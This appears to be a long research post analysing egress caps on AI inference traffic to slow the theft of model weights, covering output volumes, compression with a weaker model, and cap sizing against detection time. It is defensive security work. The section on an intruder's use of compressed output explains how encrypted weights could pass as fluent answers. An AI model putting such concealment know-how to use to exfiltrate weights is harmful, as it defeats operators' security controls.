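Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* supports the assumption that spending on inference and training is roughly balanced. It treats Altman's figure of 100 billion words per day as tokens, which gives about 36 trillion tokens per year. A leading model at the time was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took as much computation as 30 trillion tokens of inference, close to the yearly total.

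Epoch AI's explanation is that developers can trade off computation between training and inference. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much training lets them achieve the same quality with a tenth of the inference. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference. If it used 10 for training, it would need only 10 for inference to offer the same quality, reducing the total from 101 units to 20.

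Training and inference compute do not have to be exactly equal. Suppose that increasing training compute by β factors of ten reduces inference compute by α factors of ten. Total compute is lowest when a small shift in either direction adds as much compute on one side as it saves on the other, so β × training = α × inference, and training should get a share of α / (α + β). If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, the best division of 300 units is 200 for training and 100 for inference. One side should get ten times as much compute as the other only if α and β also differ by about a factor of ten, and Epoch AI finds no evidence of that. The split could still become lopsided if developers run out of ways to save on inference or misjudge demand.

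However, a developer can save on inference by training a smaller model on more text, which breaks the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. It can therefore balance its spending perfectly and still have a model too small for a lifetime quota. Greenblatt accepted this when a reader pointed him to the analysis. He replied that his argument also needs developers to stay near the Chinchilla ratio, and that the real ratio might be about ten times worse.

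More recent figures show that whole companies divide their compute fairly evenly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and inference, whereas research and development had the larger share the year before. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for inference, based on press reports of the company's projections. In a 2023 analysis, by contrast, Epoch AI wrote that the inference over a model's lifetime "often greatly exceeds the cost of training".

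But Greenblatt's calculation works only if the balance holds for a single model, and most research and development compute does not go into the models customers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

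A company that spends as much on inference as on all its research and development therefore spends roughly 4 to 10 times as much on inference as on final training runs. That would raise the 3 output tokens per parameter to between 13 and 31, and the output would stay smaller than the 8-bit weights only if each token took less than 0.3 to 0.6 bits. These token counts are probably somewhat too high, because chips do less computation per dollar in inference than in training.

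### The argument applied to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together generated 168 billion output tokens per day, according to the overview reprinted by Atlas Cloud. At that rate, they generated as many tokens as either model has parameters every 4 days, and would match V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens in about 88 days.

The assumption that training and inference use similar amounts of compute fits DeepSeek's figures well. Training V3 took about as much computation as 44 trillion tokens of inference. DeepSeek's chips processed about 434 billion tokens per day, not counting input whose results were already on disk, so inference compute matched that of the final training run after about 102 days. Over a year of steady traffic, it would reach 3.6 times the training compute, well within the range Greenblatt expected.

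DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 for each of the 37 billion parameters the model uses per token. That is 20 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends for models that use every parameter for every token. Greenblatt had suggested that mixtures of experts would help his case because they have more parameters in total. V3 has 671 billion, 18 times as many as it uses for one token, which almost exactly offsets the extra training text and leaves 22 training tokens per parameter, close to the rule's 20.

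Even so, the output quickly outgrows the weights:

| Size of a token | Output per day | Time until output equals 671 GB | Output in one year, in copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes | 672 GB | 1 day | 365 |
| 1.5 bits | 31.5 GB | 21 days | 17 |
| 0.1 bits | 2.1 GB | 320 days | 1.1 |

So even if Greenblatt's assumptions are roughly right, a lifetime quota may still be far from feasible. An error of a factor of 10 or 100 is small in an argument about orders of magnitude, but it is the difference between a thief getting no copies of the weights and getting dozens.

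Assuming steady traffic also favors a low estimate of output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold per year. If a model's traffic grew that fast, its first-year output would be 3.9 times what it would be at the launch-day rate.

### Shrinking and growing models

Greenblatt's original post made an exception for models that developers keep small so that they are cheap to serve, such as OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. He thought it was at least somewhat important to protect these models too. Such models then became more common. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Greenblatt commented that the plan looked "somewhat less compelling". He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, based on its speed of 220 tokens per second. Small sizes are more attractive for reasoning models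 because these models generate many more tokens per question, and each token costs less in a small model.

In the same comment, he pointed out that users do not usually need to see the reasoning. If it stays inside the network, the computation behind each token sent out may be greater than it was for the original GPT-4. But if GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, as Brown and colleagues assume, a model with 100 billion is 18 times smaller. To match GPT-4's computation per sent token, it would have to keep 17 tokens inside for every one it sends. Some models reason at that length on hard problems, but simple requests, such as for a recipe or an email, rarely need it. DeepSeek's R1 does not have this advantage, because it sends its reasoning to the customer.

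Another reader disagreed that models would stay small. He thought the gains from reasoning were a one-time boost and that developers would almost certainly start building larger models again in 2026. The evidence so far mostly supports him. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as V3. Moonshot AI went from 1 trillion parameters with Kimi K2 to 2.8 trillion with Kimi K3. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post about the compression research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, cites Elon Musk for the sizes of xAI's models: 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and 6 trillion for Grok 5.

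Larger models make it easier to keep output within a quota. If a developer doubles both the total and the active parameters, the same chips generate about half as many tokens, and the weights take up twice the space. Output as a share of the weights' size therefore falls to about a quarter.

But Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold per year. A provider whose chips kept pace would have to make its models about 1.8 times as large every year (the square root of 3.4) to keep the ratio constant, without storing each parameter in fewer bits. Open models have recently grown at roughly that rate. Such growth might stop the ratio from rising at that provider, but it would not reduce the 17 copies per year in the DeepSeek example to less than one.

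### Restricted flagships and mass-market models

A mass-market model almost certainly can't keep its lifetime output below the size of its weights. Suppose a model with 2 TB of weights serves for 180 days, somewhat longer than the roughly four months that GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, according to Epoch AI. If it handled all of OpenAI's API traffic at the March 2026 rate, and 5 per cent of that was output, it would write about 190 trillion tokens. These would fit into 2 TB only if compressed to 0.08 bits per token, which is below even Greenblatt's optimistic figure. Google's traffic is larger. Epoch AI estimates that about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens the company processes per second are output. If one 2 TB model wrote all of that output for 180 days, the text would have to be compressed to 0.008 bits per token.

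The calculation is very different for a flagship model that only selected customers can use. Epoch AI's figures for heavy users give an idea of the demand. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens per output token. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 per day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens at Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.7.

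This table shows how many such users a flagship can serve for 180 days before its output reaches 2 TB. The last column uses 0.5 TB, in case a thief can shrink the weights to a quarter of their size.

| Output tokens per user per day | Size of a token | Users for 2 TB | Users for 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 bytes | 2,800 | 690 |
| 5 million | 4 bytes | 560 | 140 |
| 1 million | 1.5 bits | 59,000 | 15,000 |
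| 5 million | 1.5 bits | 12,000 | 3,000 |

A lifetime quota is therefore plausible for a flagship with hundreds of heavy users, even in plain text, and for one with thousands if the operator compresses the output. Real traffic may be larger than these figures suggest. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that about 20 people working on AI safety generate 5 GB of outgoing traffic per week through their programming assistants and API calls. That is 36 MB per person per day, nine times the 4 MB that 1 million tokens take up as plain text. At that rate, the 2,800 users would fall to about 310. The estimate may include packaging as well as the text.

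A shortage of chips could push developers towards this arrangement anyway. Epoch AI expects demand for chips to outgrow supply, making the best models more expensive to use and leading everyday users to move to smaller ones. Rinberg and colleagues propose something similar for security reasons. They would put the strictest limits on the most capable models and have a weaker model write the full answers for customers. This only helps if the weaker model would be much less dangerous if stolen. If all models above a certain level of capability are equally dangerous, the company's security depends on whichever of them has the loosest limit.

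A lifetime quota also has to cover every version of a model that shares most of its weights. Otherwise, a thief could collect part of the model before an update and the rest afterwards, and the combined weights might still be useful. To make slow collection harder, Greenblatt suggests regularly shuffling the order of the model's internal units. This does not change the model's answers, but a thief would have to work out how to reorder fragments from different weeks before they fit together.

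A lifetime quota would most likely fail because the company raises it. Developers often open a restricted model to more customers once they have tested it and have enough chips. At the estimated rate of OpenAI's API, a 2 TB quota would last 11 hours. To keep its quota, a company would have to restrict the flagship permanently and release a different model to the public.

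## How legitimate output can be made smaller

A mass-market model writes too much text for a lifetime quota, but its operator can send each answer in fewer bytes. Each token of uncompressed English text takes about 32 bits but contains only one to three bits of information. To remove most of the difference, the operator needs a second language model outside the protected network.

### Two sites and two models

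In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes a service with two data centres. The inner site holds the strong model, whose weights the company wants to protect. The outer site serves customers and holds a weaker model whose theft would matter much less, such as an open model or one of the company's older models. Writing before GPT-5 existed, he suggested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the weaker model for it. The inner site also has a copy of the weaker model. The cap applies to everything sent from the inner site to the outer one.

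Each answer goes through five steps:

1. The outer site receives the customer's prompt, gives it an ID and sends both to the inner site. This is ingress, so it does not count towards the cap.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The inner site runs the weaker model on the same prompt and answer to find out how probable each token was according to that model. It uses these probabilities to compress the answer.
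4. The inner site sends the compressed answer and the ID to the outer site.
5. The outer site uses its own copy of the weaker model to restore the text and sends it to the customer.

The customer receives exactly what the strong model wrote. Tokens that the weaker model predicts correctly take up almost no space, so the data that crosses the boundary is mostly corrections to the weaker model's predictions.

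Greenblatt would train the weaker model to imitate the strong one. He would also train the strong model to write short answers that the weaker model can easily predict, as long as this barely lowers their quality. The same training would improve the guesses in speculative decoding.

### Arithmetic coding with three tokens

Suppose a customer asks about tomorrow's weather and the strong model answers "Rain is likely", which is three tokens. Arithmetic coding turns the whole answer into one number between 0 and 1. At each token, the coder divides the current range into sections, one for each possible next token, in proportion to the weaker model's probabilities, and keeps the section for the actual token.

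| Token | Probability in the weaker model | Ideal length | Range after this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 to 1 |
| " is" | 80% | 0.32 bits | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| " likely" | 25% | 2 bits | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Whole answer | 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.6 to 0.7 |

The final range is 0.1 wide, the product of the three probabilities. The inner site needs to send only enough binary digits to identify that range. The digits 1010 stand for 0.625, and any number that begins with them lies between 0.625 and 0.6875, so four bits are enough. The answer would take 112 bits as plain text.

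The outer site reverses the process using its own copy of the weaker model, which produces the same sections. The number 0.625 falls into the section for "Rain", then into the subsection for " is", and then into the one within that for " likely". In practice, the answer also includes an invisible end marker, and the decoder stops when it reaches it.

The example happened to need only four bits. *Information Capacity* (2025) gives the usual length as the ideal total rounded up, plus one bit to avoid ambiguity at the edges of the range, which would be five bits here. The extra one or two bits hardly matter in an answer of several hundred tokens.

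Simpler codes than arithmetic coding waste space on tokens that are easy to predict. In *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one that sends each token's rank in the model's list of predictions. A correct first guess always takes 2 bits, even if the model gave it a probability of 99 per cent. Arithmetic coding uses about 0.014 bits for such a token. The simpler code was only 10 to 20 per cent faster to decode.

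### Removing the randomness

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, and ordinary arithmetic coding has to encode the result of each random choice. If the model generating the text and the weaker model used to compress it both assign "big" and "large" the same probability, encoding the choice between them takes one bit, even though the weaker model predicted the probabilities perfectly.

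Greenblatt suggests that the outer site send a random seed along with the prompt, which both sites can use to generate the same random numbers. If the two models also produce the same probabilities, they select the same token, and the inner site has almost nothing to correct. He thinks the data the inner site must still send may equal the cross-entropy minus the entropy, which measures only how far the two models' probabilities differ. In the earlier example with two possible tokens, where the true probabilities were 90 and 10 per cent and the estimates 50 and 50, this would reduce the data sent from 1 bit to 0.53.

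He is not certain which coding scheme would achieve this, and the experiments described below do not test one.

### Measured compression

Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the appendix to Greenblatt's post, using Pythia, a family of small open models, and Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. He trained a larger Pythia model on Alpaca answers, trained a smaller one on the larger model's output, and then measured how well the smaller model predicted new output from the larger one. Each step used a different part of Alpaca.

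The smaller model needed less than 1 bit per token. Larger pairs of models with the same relative difference in size needed fewer bits, but Greenblatt thought this method was unlikely to get below 0.1 bits, the figure in his GPT-6 example, without further measures such as training the larger model to be predictable. The larger model always picked its most likely token, so no bits were needed to send random choices. A service that samples its answers would need more bits.

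Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sorted the conversations into 50 topics and trained an adapter for each of ten topics. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model in one kind of text. The weaker model was Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters.

The compressed size is reported as a fraction of the size of the token numbers. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each number takes log₂ 32,000 = 14.97 bits. Multiplying the fraction by 14.97 gives the compressed size in bits per token.

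| Method | Compression ratio | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, an ordinary compression program | 0.77 | 11.5 |
| Mistral-7B without an adapter | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| Adapter for a wrong topic, on average | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| Adapter chosen automatically from the prompt | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Adapter for the correct topic | 0.09 | 1.3 |

Choosing the adapter automatically gave 1.45 bits per token before rounding. The choice was correct only 55 per cent of the time, but a wrong adapter still helps. The operator could avoid most of these errors, because the inner site has the finished answer and can try all ten adapters on it. Telling the outer site which adapter to use takes four bits, or 0.02 bits per token for a 200-token answer.

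With the correct adapter, role-play and fiction took only about 0.75 bits per token, while general chat took 1.6. The adapter helped most with code and technical questions, where it reduced the ratio from 0.28 to 0.10. Overall results were nearly the same for a second collection, of conversations with ChatGPT, where adapters reduced the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10.

Rinberg and colleagues also conclude that chatbot text is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia. This seems to be a mistake, because they compare chats compressed with adapters to Wikipedia articles compressed without them. Without adapters, all three collections have almost identical compression ratios, from 0.17 to 0.18. With adapters, Wikipedia's ratio falls only to 0.148, so chats are about 1.5 times as compressible. An operator could probably do better than either result, since it has an almost unlimited supply of its own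 model's answers to train the weaker model on.

Lossless compression shrinks images and speech less than text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress small pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their raw size and speech recordings to 16.4 per cent. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC compressed them to 58.5 and 30.3 per cent. Chinchilla therefore reduced the images by a factor of about 2 and the speech by about 6, while going from 32 bits per token to 1.5 reduces text by a factor of 21.

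### Both sites must calculate the same probabilities

Arithmetic coding can fail if the two copies of the weaker model disagree even slightly. If the outer site places the border between two sections slightly differently from the inner site, the number may fall into the wrong section, and the outer site then restores a wrong token. It uses that token to predict the ones that follow, so the rest of the answer is likely to be nonsense.

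Two sites with identical weights can compute different probabilities, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yan and colleagues give an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 and then subtracting 2,048 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2,049. Subtracting 2,048 from 1 first and then adding 2,048 gives 1. A chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many tokens it processes at once. The inner site already has the whole answer and can process many tokens together, while the outer site has to restore them one by one.

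Yan and colleagues solved this with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Their encoder and decoder then matched bit for bit, though they tested this on only one type of chip. When they tried to combine two models in one coder, 16-bit calculation still failed on some texts, and they could not find where the first difference arose. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the encoder and decoder need the same tokenizer, coder settings and rule for how much earlier text the model sees.

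If the two sites cannot match their hardware and software, they can send extra bits to keep the copies synchronized. Rinberg and colleagues tested a method called PMATIC on 90 transcripts with 86,840 tokens. It used 0.75 bits per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.45, so error protection and other overhead added about 0.3 bits. They also propose restarting the coder at regular intervals so that an error affects only one block. Restarting alone may not be enough, because a wrong token remains in the text that the model uses to predict all later blocks. They acknowledge that the method needs more work.

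### Computing cost and delay

The outer site has to run the weaker model once for every token it restores. Yan and colleagues found that an existing program, running a very small 0.5-billion-parameter model on one H100 chip, decoded 14.3 KB of Wikipedia text per second. The chip was idle for much of that time because the program copied long lists of probabilities to the CPU at every step. Their own version avoids this copying and is 2.3 to 3.0 times as fast, or about 33 to 43 KB per second.

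DeepSeek's fleet produced an average of 7.8 MB of text per second in February 2025. Restoring that text at those speeds would take about 180 to 240 H100 chips, compared with roughly 1,800 in the fleet. A weaker model the size of Mistral-7B would take more computation, but a well-optimised service might need only a similar number of chips. Mistral-7B has about a fifth as many parameters as the 37 billion that DeepSeek's models use per token, so it should need about a fifth of the roughly 1,050 chips that DeepSeek used for decode, or about 210. The inner site also has to run the weaker model, but it can process several tokens in one pass.

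A smaller weaker model takes less compute to run but predicts text less accurately. Adams and colleagues, again using a model with 0.5 billion parameters, compressed text to about a seventh of its size at up to 181 KB per second on an older A100 chip. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 4.6 bits per token, three times as many as Rinberg and colleagues needed with Mistral-7B and adapters, though on different text. A larger weaker model would compress better, but it would also be a more valuable target at the outer site.

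Customers would notice a delay if the outer site could not keep up with the strong model. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the chip handled 256 pieces of text at once, so 14.3 KB per second comes to only about 14 tokens per second for each piece. That would be too slow for DeepSeek's customers, who received 20 to 22 tokens per second, but the faster version reaches 32 to 42. Yan and colleagues also tried predicting six tokens in one step. This made decoding a single text up to 5.7 times as fast, but it made the compressed files two to three times as large, which would undo much of the benefit for an output cap.

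### Packing answers together

Compression also makes packaging, the data that network protocols add to each message, a larger share of the output. Common protocols add at least 71 bytes, or 568 bits, per message. If the inner site sends an answer ten tokens at a time and each token compresses to 1.5 bits, the tokens in each message take up 15 bits and the packaging takes up nearly 40 times as much.

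Greenblatt would therefore put many answers into one message, for example ten tokens from each of 128 customers. The standard packaging then adds 0.44 bits per token. The outer site already knows which 128 prompts belong to each message, so he would prefer a new protocol in which a message needs only an ID of 8 or 16 bits. With a 16-bit ID, the packaging adds about 0.01 bits per token.

Sending answers in pieces also makes the output slightly larger if the coder has to finish each piece separately. With ten-token pieces, the one or two bits needed to end each piece add 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token. At DeepSeek's speed, customers would also receive a ten-token piece only about every half second.

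### An intruder's use of compressed output

Compression removes a clue that might reveal a theft. If a service sends plain text and an intruder replaces answers with encrypted pieces of the weights, customers receive gibberish and complain. In the compressed service, the outer site feeds whatever bits it receives into the weaker model's decoder. Encrypted weights look random, so they act as the random numbers the weaker model would use to choose its tokens, and the decoder produces fluent text. Because the decoder also has the customer's prompt, the text answers the question, though only as well as the weaker model can.

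An intruder could therefore use all the bits of some answers, and the customers who received them would notice only that the service seemed less intelligent than usual. The operator could check for this by storing the strong model's answers at the inner site and comparing some of them with what customers received. This works only if the intruder doesn't also control the stored copies.

### Shorter answers

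An operator can save more if the customer does not need the strong model's exact words. In another experiment, Rinberg and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to solve 90 competition math problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to work out the answer. They compressed the results with Mistral-7B.

The original solutions had a compression ratio of 0.073, and the rewrites 0.039. Generating ten rewrites and sending the one that compressed best lowered the ratio to 0.034. These ratios equal about 1.1 bits per token for the original solutions and 0.5 to 0.6 for the rewrites, counted per token of the original. The rewrites were about a quarter as long, but the compressed size fell by only about half, because the model had removed phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore" that take up almost no space once compressed. Without compression,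 the same rewriting would reduce the size by about three quarters.

Choosing the most compressible solution changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. But accuracy in mathematics is a narrow test. A student who wants to understand a proof might find the short version useless, and Rinberg and colleagues did not measure clarity or teaching value. They also point out that customers may not know they are reading a rewritten answer.

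### Ten yes/no answers

The most extreme method sends only ten bits per problem. The small model at the outer site drafts a solution and generates ten yes/no questions about it, such as whether it applies a tax rate to the right items. The strong model answers each question with one bit, and the small model uses the answers to revise its solution. The questions can travel to the inner site without counting towards the cap, or the inner site can generate them with an identical copy of the small model.

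Rinberg and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Opus 4.5 as the strong one. Of the problems that Opus got right and Haiku got wrong, Haiku could solve 23 to 72 per cent after the ten answers on five easier benchmarks, and 7 to 38 per cent on three harder ones. A full answer from Opus averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, so ten bits amount to 0.01 to 0.06 bits per token.

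Most of this improvement did not come from Opus. As a control, Haiku also answered its own questions, which requires no output from the strong model at all:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved when Haiku answers | Solved when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
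| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

On average, the ten bits from Opus added only about 2 percentage points. The highest figure, 72 per cent, comes from 12 problems. In 31 per cent of the successful cases, Opus had answered "yes" to every question, which suggests that Haiku could often find the mistake just by checking its own work.

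Even the small advantage is uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about whether Opus could see the benchmark's correct answers. In a variant where Opus had to rely on its own solutions and a judge could end the questioning early, Haiku solved 22.0 per cent of the problems with Opus's help and 21.9 per cent without it. These figures include problems that Opus had also failed. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

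Nobody has tested the method on open-ended writing, such as essays or advice, where a yes/no question may have no correct answer. So far, it looks more like a way to improve the weaker model's answers than a way to deliver the strong model's own answers.

### Keeping intermediate text inside

An operator can also reduce output by sending fewer tokens, most clearly by leaving out the model's reasoning, which Greenblatt would normally keep at the inner site. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic, finds that reasoning makes DeepSeek-R1's output longer and more variable in length. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), R1 has the highest ratio of output to input among the models singled out for comparison.

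The saving depends on how much of the output is reasoning. DeepSeek has not published a breakdown for February 2025, but suppose R1 generated half of the 168 billion tokens per day and three quarters of its tokens were reasoning. Keeping the reasoning inside would then reduce output by 37.5 per cent, to 105 billion tokens per day. The copy time for plain text would rise from one day to 1.6 days. Customers could no longer check how the model reached its answer, and the inner site would have to store any reasoning that the model might use later in the conversation.

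Some services generate several drafts of each answer and choose the best. If the service chooses at the inner site, only one draft has to leave. With ten drafts, this cuts the output to about a tenth, which is still as much as a service that generates only one draft would send. The operator can reduce the output a little more by choosing the draft that compresses best. In the mathematics test by Rinberg and colleagues, picking the most compressible of ten ordinary solutions reduced the size by 14 per cent, but the strong model had to generate ten times as much text.

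Programming assistants could allow a much larger reduction. In the earlier example, an assistant wrote 50,000 tokens over 50 steps. If it ran its commands at the inner site and sent out only the finished change and a summary, totaling 2,000 tokens, output would fall by a factor of 25. Customers would have to keep their code at the operator's site, whereas many assistants now work on the customer's own computer. The operator would also need to carefully separate the machines that run customers' code from those that hold the weights.

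### Moving heavy users next to the servers

AI developers are often heavy users of their own models. Greenblatt proposes an intermediate site next to the inner one, where approved researchers can use the model without sending the results off the premises. One limit would apply to what the inner site sends to the intermediate site, and another to what leaves the premises. A researcher could generate a billion tokens of test data, analyse them at the intermediate site and take away only a chart. He also suggests a discount for outside customers who can work this way.

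Moving employees to a second site makes little difference for a mass-market service. If 1,000 employees each cause 36 MB of outgoing traffic per day, as in the earlier estimate for a group of AI safety researchers, that is 36 GB, or about 5 per cent of the 672 GB that DeepSeek's models wrote. For an unreleased flagship, employees may account for nearly all the output, so moving them could remove most of it from the outer line. The company would then have to guard the second site and search the people who work there for storage devices.

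### The effect on DeepSeek's fleet

The table shows how large DeepSeek's 168 billion output tokens per day would be, compared with its 671 GB of weights, if they compressed as well as the text in the experiments. The true sizes would probably be somewhat larger, because DeepSeek's vocabulary is bigger than Mistral-7B's and each of its tokens holds slightly more text.

| Form of the output | Bits per token | Output per day | Copy time |
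|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 672 GB | 1 day |
| gzip | 11.5 | 242 GB | 2.8 days |
| Mistral-7B without adapters | 2.7 | 57 GB | 12 days |
| Mistral-7B with automatically chosen adapters | 1.5 | 31.5 GB | 21 days |
| Brief rewrites, as for mathematics problems | 0.5–0.6 | 11–12 GB | 55–63 days |

The brief rewrites are the least certain, since most customers do not ask for solutions to competition problems. For the lossless methods, the main uncertainty is overhead. If DeepSeek needed 0.3 bits per token to keep the two copies of the weaker model synchronized and another 0.2 to send answers in pieces, the total would rise from 1.5 bits per token to 2. The fleet would then send out 42 GB per day, and the copy time would be 16 days. With identical hardware and software at both sites and well-filled messages, the fleet could stay close to 1.5 bits per token and a copy time of 21 days.

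## Where a cap can sit between peak load and theft

If DeepSeek compressed its answers to 1.5 bits per token, a cap equal to the fleet's average output would give a copy time of 21 days. The company could not set the cap that low, because customers would want more text than it allowed for a large part of every day. The cap has to exceed demand in the busiest hour by some margin, and a thief can use whatever capacity customers leave unused.

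### The condition for a workable cap

Let P be the highest legitimate output in bytes per second, h the headroom, and T the copy time the defender needs, in seconds. The cap C then has a lower and an upper limit:

h × P ≤ C ≤ W / T

A workable cap exists only if h × P is below W / T.

Suppose a service sends out at most 100 KB per second and its operator wants a headroom of 1.5, so the cap has to be at least 150 KB per second. The weights take up 1 TB. If the defender needs 60 days, W / T is 193 KB per second, and any cap between 150 and 193 KB per second works. If the defender needs 90 days, W / T falls to 129 KB per second and no cap works. The operator then has to shrink the output, accept less headroom, or accept the 77 days that a cap of 150 KB per second provides.

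### How much time the defender needs

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft: too fast for anyone to step in, days to weeks, and months to years. These speeds suggest rough values for T. The table shows the cap each value gives for DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of weights, and the peak output that fits under that cap with a headroom of 1.5.

| Copy time needed | Highest cap | Peak output as plain text | Peak output at 1.5 bits per token |
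|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.8 MB/s | 1.3 million tokens/s | 28 million tokens/s |
| 1 week | 1.1 MB/s | 185,000 tokens/s | 3.9 million tokens/s |
| 30 days | 259 KB/s | 43,000 tokens/s | 920,000 tokens/s |
| 180 days | 43 KB/s | 7,200 tokens/s | 153,000 tokens/s |
| 1 year | 21 KB/s | 3,500 tokens/s | 76,000 tokens/s |

DeepSeek's fleet generated about 1.9 million tokens per second on average in February 2025 and perhaps 2.4 million at the peak. Sent as plain text, the peak load would exceed a cap that makes copying the weights take even one day. Compressed, it would fit under a cap that makes copying take a week, but not one that makes it take 30 days. A single node generating 14,800 tokens per second could run under a cap that makes copying take 30 days with plain text, or more than a year with compression.

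The row an operator needs depends on how quickly it can notice a leak and cut the connection. An automated system can do this within seconds of an alarm, but a false alarm would take a paid service offline, so most companies would probably want a person to look first. Rinberg and colleagues suggest responding gradually by limiting suspected users' output, isolating suspected machines, contacting the users, and calling in the incident team if several alarms indicate a leak. Each step can take hours or days.

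Brown and colleagues express the same problem as a probability. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the leak each day, and the copy takes T days, the theft succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T

Solving for T gives the copy time that keeps the thief's chance below a chosen level:

| Chance of detection per day | Copy time for a 10% chance of theft | Copy time for a 1% chance of theft |
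|---|---|---|
| 1% | 229 days | 458 days |
| 5% | 45 days | 90 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 44 days |
| 20% | 10 days | 21 days |

Doubling the daily chance of detection is therefore worth about as much as halving the cap, and it may be much cheaper.

Brown and colleagues keep p fixed for simplicity, but a thief who uses the whole allowance is easier to notice than one who uses a hundredth of it. If p falls in proportion to the speed of the leak, slowing down gains the thief almost nothing, since a tenth of the daily risk over ten times as many days adds up to about the same risk. But if leaks below some speed would go unnoticed, a patient thief will stay below that speed, and the copy time the defender needs will depend on how long the model remains worth having, rather than on detection.

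Stolen weights may stay valuable to a commercial rival for a matter of months, given that GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about four. They could be misused for longer. Anthropic introduced its egress controls together with safeguards meant to keep its models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that could help with that in 2026 could still help in 2028, even if better models had come out by then, so an operator who worries mainly about such uses should not count on the weights becoming less dangerous over time.

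### How high the peak is

The daily cycle is the easiest part of the peak to measure. DeepSeek ran 1.23 times as many nodes at its busiest time as on average, according to the DeepSeek overview that Atlas Cloud reprinted. But node counts change slowly, so they don't reflect surges that last seconds or minutes.

During those surges, a node's chips limit how fast it can write, however many customers arrive. A cap at twice DeepSeek's average would be 29,600 tokens per second per node. The tuned SGLang software that LMSYS described reached 22,282 on eight H100 chips. The developers of vLLM, another open-source program for running language models, report 2,200 tokens per second per H200 chip in "production-like" use, or 17,600 per node. Both rates would fit under the cap, but an eight-chip B200 node at full load would exceed it.

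The same reasoning works for the fleet. If the number of decode nodes rose in proportion to the total, about 161 were running at the peak. If all of them ran at the SGLang rate, they would send out 14.3 MB of plain text per second. A cap at twice the fleet's average, or 15.6 MB per second, would still cover that.

Site failures require more headroom. When one of three equally busy sites goes down, the other two must each carry 50 per cent more traffic. If each site has its own cap, that cap must be 1.5 times the site's normal peak, even though total demand has not changed. Including the daily cycle, the peak is 1.23 × 1.5 = 1.84 times the average, so a cap at twice the average is 9 per cent above it.

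Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens has been growing tenfold per year, or 21 per cent per month. At that rate, growth would use up the remaining 9 per cent in about two weeks. The launch of a popular model could use it up in a day. The operator therefore has to raise the cap regularly or add more separately capped sites. Raising the cap shortens the time needed to copy the weights, unless the weights grow too.

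Other traffic also has to fit under the cap, such as the commands that administrators type from outside and the machines' replies. Greenblatt expects that this traffic "can be tiny in aggregate". That is plausible for typed commands, but an operator that sends detailed logs to an outside monitoring service could easily send more bytes of logs than of answers.

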